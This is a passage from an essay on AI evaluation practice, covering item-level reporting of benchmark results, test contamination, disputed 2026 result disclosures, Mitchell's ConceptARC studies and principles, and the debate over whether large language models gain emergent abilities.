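Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has drawbacks. Labelling test items is slow, and choosing which features to label takes expertise. Breakdowns of the results take up space in a paper, although researchers can put them online. Privacy concerns sometimes prevent researchers from releasing results at all.

The article's most important concession is that small subsets of data produce false patterns. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the topic, and takes a test with ten questions on each of 20 topics. In about four tests out of five, it will score 50% or less on at least one topic by chance, and a careless reader will conclude that it is weak there. The article recommends using large and varied tests, choosing in advance which features to analyze, and correcting for the number of comparisons.

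The article doesn't discuss data contamination, although a researcher who followed the third and fourth guidelines exactly could end up putting the questions and answers online.

Later writers disagree about how much of a test to withhold. Canada's AI safety institute wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?* for the AAIMES Network, an international group of such institutes. The guidance warns that developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators need to withhold a large share of a test to gain much protection. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) puts more weight on openness, because developers can filter known questions out of their training data and outsiders can investigate suspected leaks. Filtering works only if developers want to do it, and OpenAI's search for exam questions showed that a filter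 can easily miss a paraphrase.

The same paper accepts compromises, such as releasing results after a fixed delay or only to people whose identity has been verified. A delay protects a test while it is in use, but developers may have replaced the models by the time anyone sees the details. Restricted access lets a few people check the results, but everyone else has to trust them. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, publishes its questions but keeps the answers on its own server. This prevents models from memorising the answer key, but a developer could still pay people to answer the questions and then train on their answers. Keeping the questions secret doesn't fully protect a test either, because anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there.

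For a test like the bar exam, a partial release would achieve most of the article's aims. OpenAI could have published the subject, format and score of each question and kept the wording private. Readers would have seen whether GPT-4 was weak on property law, for example. They could not have checked for badly written questions, so an independent reviewer would still have needed to see the whole test.

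### What has changed since 2023

The Canadian guidance adopts only part of the proposal. It recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose, methods and limitations, the model's settings and any conflicts of interest, and that they report a margin of error with almost every score. A model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so a rival that gets 87 right is not necessarily better. The guidance is voluntary and does not call for item-level results or breakdowns by type of item.

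*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common file format for test results, with an optional file for item-level data, and a public database that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Much information was missing from the collected results. For example, 98% of entries did not record which service or software ran the model. This information can explain conflicting results, such as the published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on the same benchmark, which differed because the testers had used different software.

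Batzner and colleagues also reran some of the HELM tests and compared the new results with the official ones item by item. On one reasoning test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia answered and got a few questions right. The official zero was due to a technical fault, not a complete lack of ability, and readers could not have discovered this from the average score alone.

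OpenEval, the database that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Its creators used it to examine an old test of simple deduction. In a typical item, a model reads that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, then has to name what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped items by which models got them right, the groups matched the correct answers almost perfectly, with one group for "sheep", one for "wolf", and one for "mouse" and "cat". The scores therefore depended partly on which animal a model tended to name, not only on its ability to deduce.

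A recent equivalent of the 4% figure is hard to find. Batzner and colleagues still describe standardised item-level data as rare, and a database can only include data that someone has chosen to release. Burnell later led the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a framework for comparing AI systems with human cognitive abilities.

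### Two disputed kinds of omission in November 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the result. But the model used a setup adapted for it, and on the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reported elsewhere that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. A reader who saw only the 100% would think OpenAI's model was ahead, although Anthropic's scored higher when both used the same setup.

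Both of OpenAI's figures are useful. The higher one shows what the model can do with suitable software around it, and the lower one allows a fair comparison with other models. ARC Prize reported the results well by publishing both, but a headline can easily misrepresent them. The four guidelines in *Science* do not mention test setups, but the Canadian guidance does.

The other case is harder to resolve. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* the following month. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,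 saying it could accelerate other developers.

Redaction had mattered less earlier in the year. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions it noted. In November, readers had to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they could not see. Anthropic's reason may be good, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors. But a company could give the same reason for hiding evidence that was merely embarrassing. Restricted access is still much better than none, because METR could examine the evidence and tell readers that important parts were missing.

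### Marking the reasoning as well as the answer

Mitchell's group has published results in the way the *Science* article recommends. It used puzzles like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the 2019 test that began the series ARC-AGI-3 belongs to. Each ARC puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), Mitchell and two colleagues wrote easier puzzles and grouped them by 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". People scored above 80% on every concept, while GPT-4 scored below 30% on all but one.

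By 2025 the averages had changed a lot. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), a study from Mitchell's group, Beger, Yi and colleagues gave the 480 puzzles to three reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% right when it received the grids as numbers representing colours and could write and run small programs. People got 73% right on their first attempt.

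The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer and marked it separately. In one puzzle, the right answer is the colour in the middle of a row. A human participant gave that rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead used the colours' number codes, which the designers had meant to be arbitrary. It found the numbers that appeared least often, sorted them and chose the second smallest, which gave the right answer.

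About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers had not intended, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify another 19% of people's rules. If all of those were wrong or unintended, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw coloured grids, so they had no number codes to exploit. The rule a model states may not be the one it used to find its answer, although the two matched in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

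When the puzzles were given as pictures instead of numbers, the average score understated the three models' understanding rather than overstating it. The models got far fewer grids right, but they often understood the puzzle. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, partly because the models had trouble judging a grid's size from a picture.

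Beger and colleagues acknowledge that an unintended rule is not a mistake if it works. It becomes a problem when it fails on the next grid, so the natural follow-up is to test each rule on more grids. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,600 new puzzles and ten test grids for each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the grids right on average, ranging from 83.27% for the concept "center" to 33.30% for "count".

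No model got all ten grids right on more than 24% of the puzzles. A model with an independent 63% chance on each grid would get all ten right only about 1% of the time, so the best model had probably learned some rules properly and others only partly. The study tested only models that anyone can download, so the strongest commercial systems may do better. A program generated the puzzles, which nobody can yet do as easily for good bar exam essays. Researchers can therefore publish one set of puzzles and test the next model on another, which eases the contamination problem.

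### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell turned this approach into general advice in *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*, published in *AI Magazine* in 2026. She wants researchers to:

1. watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines;
2. doubt their hypotheses, and run control experiments to test other explanations;
3. vary the test items;
4. investigate how a system gets its answers;
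5. distinguish what a system is able to do from how it performs on a particular task;
6. study failures and take negative results seriously.

The sixth principle depends most directly on item-level results. In her post *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell imagines a model that scores 88% and advises researchers to look at the 12% it got wrong.

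Mitchell considers the second principle perhaps the most important. She gave an example in an August 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* An AI system had done well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. As a control, researchers asked the same questions without showing it the diagrams, and it could still answer them, apparently because something in the wording gave the answers away. Mitchell said that computer scientists rarely learn to design such experiments, and that nobody had ever offered her a course in it.

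Mitchell's model for good practice is psychology, where researchers spend years testing one another's explanations. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later, a second team suggested that the babies just liked how the climbing puppet bounced when it reached the top. In 2024 a repeat of the experiment across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

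That took 17 years, but AI developers replace their models within months. Beger and colleagues had not tested any newer models by the time a major AI conference accepted their study for 2026. Mitchell complains that people use the speed of progress to dismiss negative results, but their objection is reasonable when the question is what current systems can do. The best answer is to make tests quick to repeat. Beger and colleagues released all their data, including their marks for each rule, so another team can build on their work to test newer models.

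## Claims that large models gain sudden new abilities

AI developers replace their models so often that a test is more useful if it also gives some idea of what the next model will do. In 2022 researchers reported that for some abilities this was impossible, because small models showed no trace of them. They called these abilities "emergent". The word now has three meanings in discussions of AI:

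- a sudden jump in a test score as models get larger;
- an ability that nobody explicitly trained a model to have;
- in complexity science, which studies systems with many interacting parts, a reorganisation that lets a simpler description predict what the system will do.

A model could learn to translate without specific training, for instance, and still improve gradually. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, blames confusion over the term for muddled discussions among journalists, researchers and members of Congress.

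The claim that large models gain sudden new abilities comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Scores stay close to chance until models reach a certain size and then rise well above chance, so extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

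The best-known example is three-digit addition. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues reported that versions of GPT-3 with up to about 6 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network) got at most 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. But the models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell smoothly as they grew. Ganguli and colleagues compared this contrast to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day.

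Researchers could also draw the wrong conclusion from a model's failures. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its creators suggested that its basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and 540 billion parameters.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei and colleagues mentioned in 2022 that strict scoring might hide gradual progress. The Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed this into a rival explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

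Testers usually count a sum as right only if every digit is right. Suppose the answer has four digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is then

p × p × p × p = p⁴.

The values of p below roughly reproduce GPT-3's scores. They are an illustration, not measured data.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting the whole answer right | GPT-3 version with a similar score |
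|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 2.7 | 1% | 6 billion |
| 0.53 | 1.9 | 8% | 13 billion |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 81% | 175 billion |

Going from 6 to 13 billion parameters roughly doubles a model's size, and going from 13 to 175 billion doubles it almost four more times. In the illustration, the chance of getting a digit right rises by 21 percentage points in the first step and by 42 in the second. Single-digit accuracy therefore improves less per doubling in the second step, yet the score for whole answers rises by 7 points in the first step and by 73 in the second.

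Schaeffer and colleagues say that the assumption of independent digits is false. One mistake in carrying can make several digits of a sum wrong. The researchers tested the idea on answers from GPT-3 models, which they asked to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted how many pieces of each answer they would have to change to correct it, the improvement was smooth instead of sudden.

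They also gave the models more questions, because a model with a weak ability can score zero on a short test. A model that gets 0.3% of sums right, for example, will get none right on a 100-question test about three times in four. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

Sudden jumps on multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is a single letter. If a model gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 35%, it scores nothing. A slightly better model might give them 34% and 33% and get full marks. Schaeffer and colleagues found such jumps in Google's LaMDA models, and the jumps disappeared when they scored the probabilities instead of the chosen answers.

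More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on the BIG-bench tasks appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That figure alone is weak evidence that the rules caused the jumps, since most jumps would appear under those rules anyway if most tasks used them. Schaeffer and colleagues gave stronger evidence by creating jumps where nobody had reported any. They took image-recognition networks that improved smoothly and gave credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

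The paper states that it does not rule out real emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. He said of artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities) that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Experiments on arithmetic and image recognition cannot support such a broad forecast.

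### Wei's reply, and later tests

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replied that people want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is not much use. A later survey, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), gives a clearer example. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000.

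Wei also pointed to tasks on which performance still jumped when the scoring gave partial credit, such as converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. And he said that a smooth score would be very valuable if it could predict when the strict score would rise, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of this. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*

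This seems the right test of the mirage argument. Like an average, an all-or-nothing score discards information, and recovering that information is most useful if it gives advance warning. The early results were discouraging. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), Wu and Lo studied a word-unscrambling task. The partial-credit score that Schaeffer and colleagues had used for arithmetic improved at first, then levelled off, and tracked exact answers poorly.

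Other researchers found abrupt changes that did not depend on strict scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues followed three models through training. Scores on two broad knowledge tests stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level, then rose. They found the same turning point when they measured the probability a model assigned to the right answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes under continuous measures.

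Berti and colleagues, who have updated their survey since 2025, describe several newer experiments. In one, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. But pooling models with different designs and training data could blur jumps that happen at different sizes in different model families.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, identical except for their random starting points. Near the size at which an ability appeared, some runs learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. A developer who trained only one model at each size might therefore see a sudden jump or gradual improvement, depending on chance. In a related experiment on a knowledge test, successful and failed runs still formed two distinct groups under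 a continuous score. These results explain how both sides could be partly right, although the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

A sudden jump in ability can also be both real and predictable. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, a model learned almost none of their facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above a threshold, it began to learn them. The change also appeared in the loss. The threshold varied with model size according to a formula, which the researchers then checked on facts from Wikipedia.

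Forecasts of test scores have improved too, but over limited ranges. One method estimates a larger model's loss from smaller models and converts the loss into a score. Its relative errors were about 5% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 10% for one with 13 billion. Another method fine-tunes small models on the task, but its forecasts extend only to models trained at up to four times the scale.

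Loss can also be a poor guide to how well a model does on tests. Elhady and colleagues (2025) further trained two copies of a mostly English model on Basque text, mixing in some English for one of them. Both became equally good at predicting Basque text, but only the copy trained with some English suddenly improved on the test questions.

### What Mitchell means by emergence

Mitchell's best-known early remark on this subject was about abilities that models had not been trained for, rather than sudden jumps in ability. In Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* (2023), she said she did not know how the models did it or whether they could do it as generally as people, "but they've challenged my views". In one of the article's examples, a philosopher typed in a program to calculate the 83rd Fibonacci number, and GPT gave the right result. It had probably not just memorized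 the answer, because it got the number wrong when asked for it directly.

Two years later, Mitchell argued that such surprises do not amount to emergence, and neither do jumps. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, take their definition from complexity science. (David Krakauer works at the Santa Fe Institute, and John Krakauer is a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University.)

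Krakauer and colleagues use the example of a fluid. A glass of water contains trillions of trillions of molecules, and describing it at that level would require tracking the position and momentum of each one. Fluid dynamics instead uses bulk properties such as mass and pressure, yet it still predicts how the water will flow. Replacing many small details with a few large-scale quantities is called coarse-graining. Krakauer and colleagues call a property emergent only if a simpler description of this kind exists and makes good predictions, whether or not the property appears suddenly.

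They list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

1. Scaling: adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly at some point, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation needs a new description.
3. Compression: the system forms a condensed internal representation and makes use of it.
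4. Novel bases: the system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks for the patterns it encounters.
5. Generalization: what the system gains from one task helps it with different ones.

Krakauer and colleagues use the term "knowledge-out" emergence when complex behaviour comes out of simple parts. For example, silicon and oxygen form quartz, which can turn pressure into electricity, although nothing about the atoms was tuned to produce that effect. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters to fit vast amounts of human writing, so an impressive ability may only reflect the training data.

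Test scores cannot show whether a model's new ability is emergent, even if they rise abruptly. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last line, but nobody would call the finished program emergent. Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of what has changed inside the network.

### Evidence from inside networks

The paper's firmest claim of emergence is about a convolutional network, a type often used for images, rather than a language model. Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard studied the network in unpublished work. As such networks grow, their errors on new data can fall, rise and then fall again. Krakauer and colleagues do not count this as emergence, because simple statistical methods do the same. But Guth and Ménard found that the peak in errors coincided with a change in the overall pattern of the network's weights, which Krakauer and colleagues call an emergent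 capability.

One candidate they name for language models is a study in which the loss dropped suddenly just as a network acquired an internal representation of grammar. They find some work on abstract units inside transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, relatively compelling. They accept some evidence of generalization, since models trained on text can continue numerical series from physical systems without further training.

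Krakauer and colleagues are more doubtful about OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence that the model used this representation weak, which seems harsh. According to Scientific American, when the researchers changed a black piece to white in the representation, the model changed its moves to match. Their more serious doubt rests on a later analysis, which found that the supposed board model was a large "bag of heuristics", in which case it might not be much simpler than the network itself.

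### Doing more with less

Krakauer and colleagues argue that even an emergent capability is not intelligence. A calculator has many efficient methods but cannot draw an analogy between them or adapt one to a new purpose. A physicist can apply a single rule, that a force or signal weakens with the square of the distance, to gravity, electricity and sound. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less", and use "more with more" for adding a separate method for each problem. They conclude that language models show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence in them is unproven.

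One of their arguments is that people can learn from a sentence what would otherwise take long practice. In an experiment on learning associations between symbols, spoken instructions reorganised activity in people's brains within minutes, while monkeys needed laborious training to reach a similar pattern. The paper says nobody has shown this in a language model. But language models routinely take on new tasks from written instructions. The missing evidence is a comparison of their internal activity before and after the instruction, which researchers could carry out.

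Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, objects that most human thinking would fail this standard. In a classic experiment, people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. The solution is to aim weak rays from several directions, but only 3 of 15 people found it without being told that the story was relevant. Expertise can also be narrow. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the better players had more trouble adapting.

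Kilov concludes that if such people count as intelligent, a machine made of millions of specialised modules could too. His evidence shows that "more with less" is a poor way to distinguish people from machines, because people often fail to do it, but the distinction is still meaningful. In another version of the tumour experiment, everyone found the solution once the researchers told them to use the story, and Kilov accepts that the physicist's distance rule is a real case of emergent intelligence.

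### Whether the definition changes any predictions

For some purposes the dispute is only about terminology. A new model that can suddenly break into computer networks is equally dangerous whether it relies on one compact mechanism or a million special cases. Krakauer and colleagues expect many of the models' capabilities to exceed human ones, as a calculator's do, so their view on whether models are intelligent implies no limit on what models can achieve. They also admit that they have no theory of which tasks models will master just by getting larger.

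The definition is more useful for predicting whether an ability will carry over to unfamiliar problems. Suppose two models score 80% on three-digit sums, one by carrying digits correctly most of the time and the other by combining thousands of remembered patterns. The first should still get many five-digit sums right, while the second could fail at nearly all of them. Mitchell's altered puzzles test models for this kind of robustness through their answers alone. Knowing the mechanism might let researchers predict failures before running the test.

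Some evidence of this kind now exists. Berti and colleagues, who adopt the paper's standard, describe a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues of how models solve abstract problems, including letter puzzles like those Mitchell used. Some components in the early layers replace the specific letters or words with abstract variables. Components in the middle layers identify the pattern among the variables, and later ones turn the result back into text. Yang's team built a decoder that identified the correct variable more than 98% of the time, even for words they had not used to build it. They found this arrangement in three families of models, but four versions of the older and smaller GPT-2 lacked a robust form of it and did badly on the task.

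This is much closer than a rising test score to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. It describes, in a few steps, a mechanism that works on unfamiliar words. It does not show that the models would cope with Mitchell's made-up alphabets, which also change the order of the letters. According to Berti and colleagues, nobody has yet looked for such a mechanism behind most of the 137 emergent abilities on Wei's full list.
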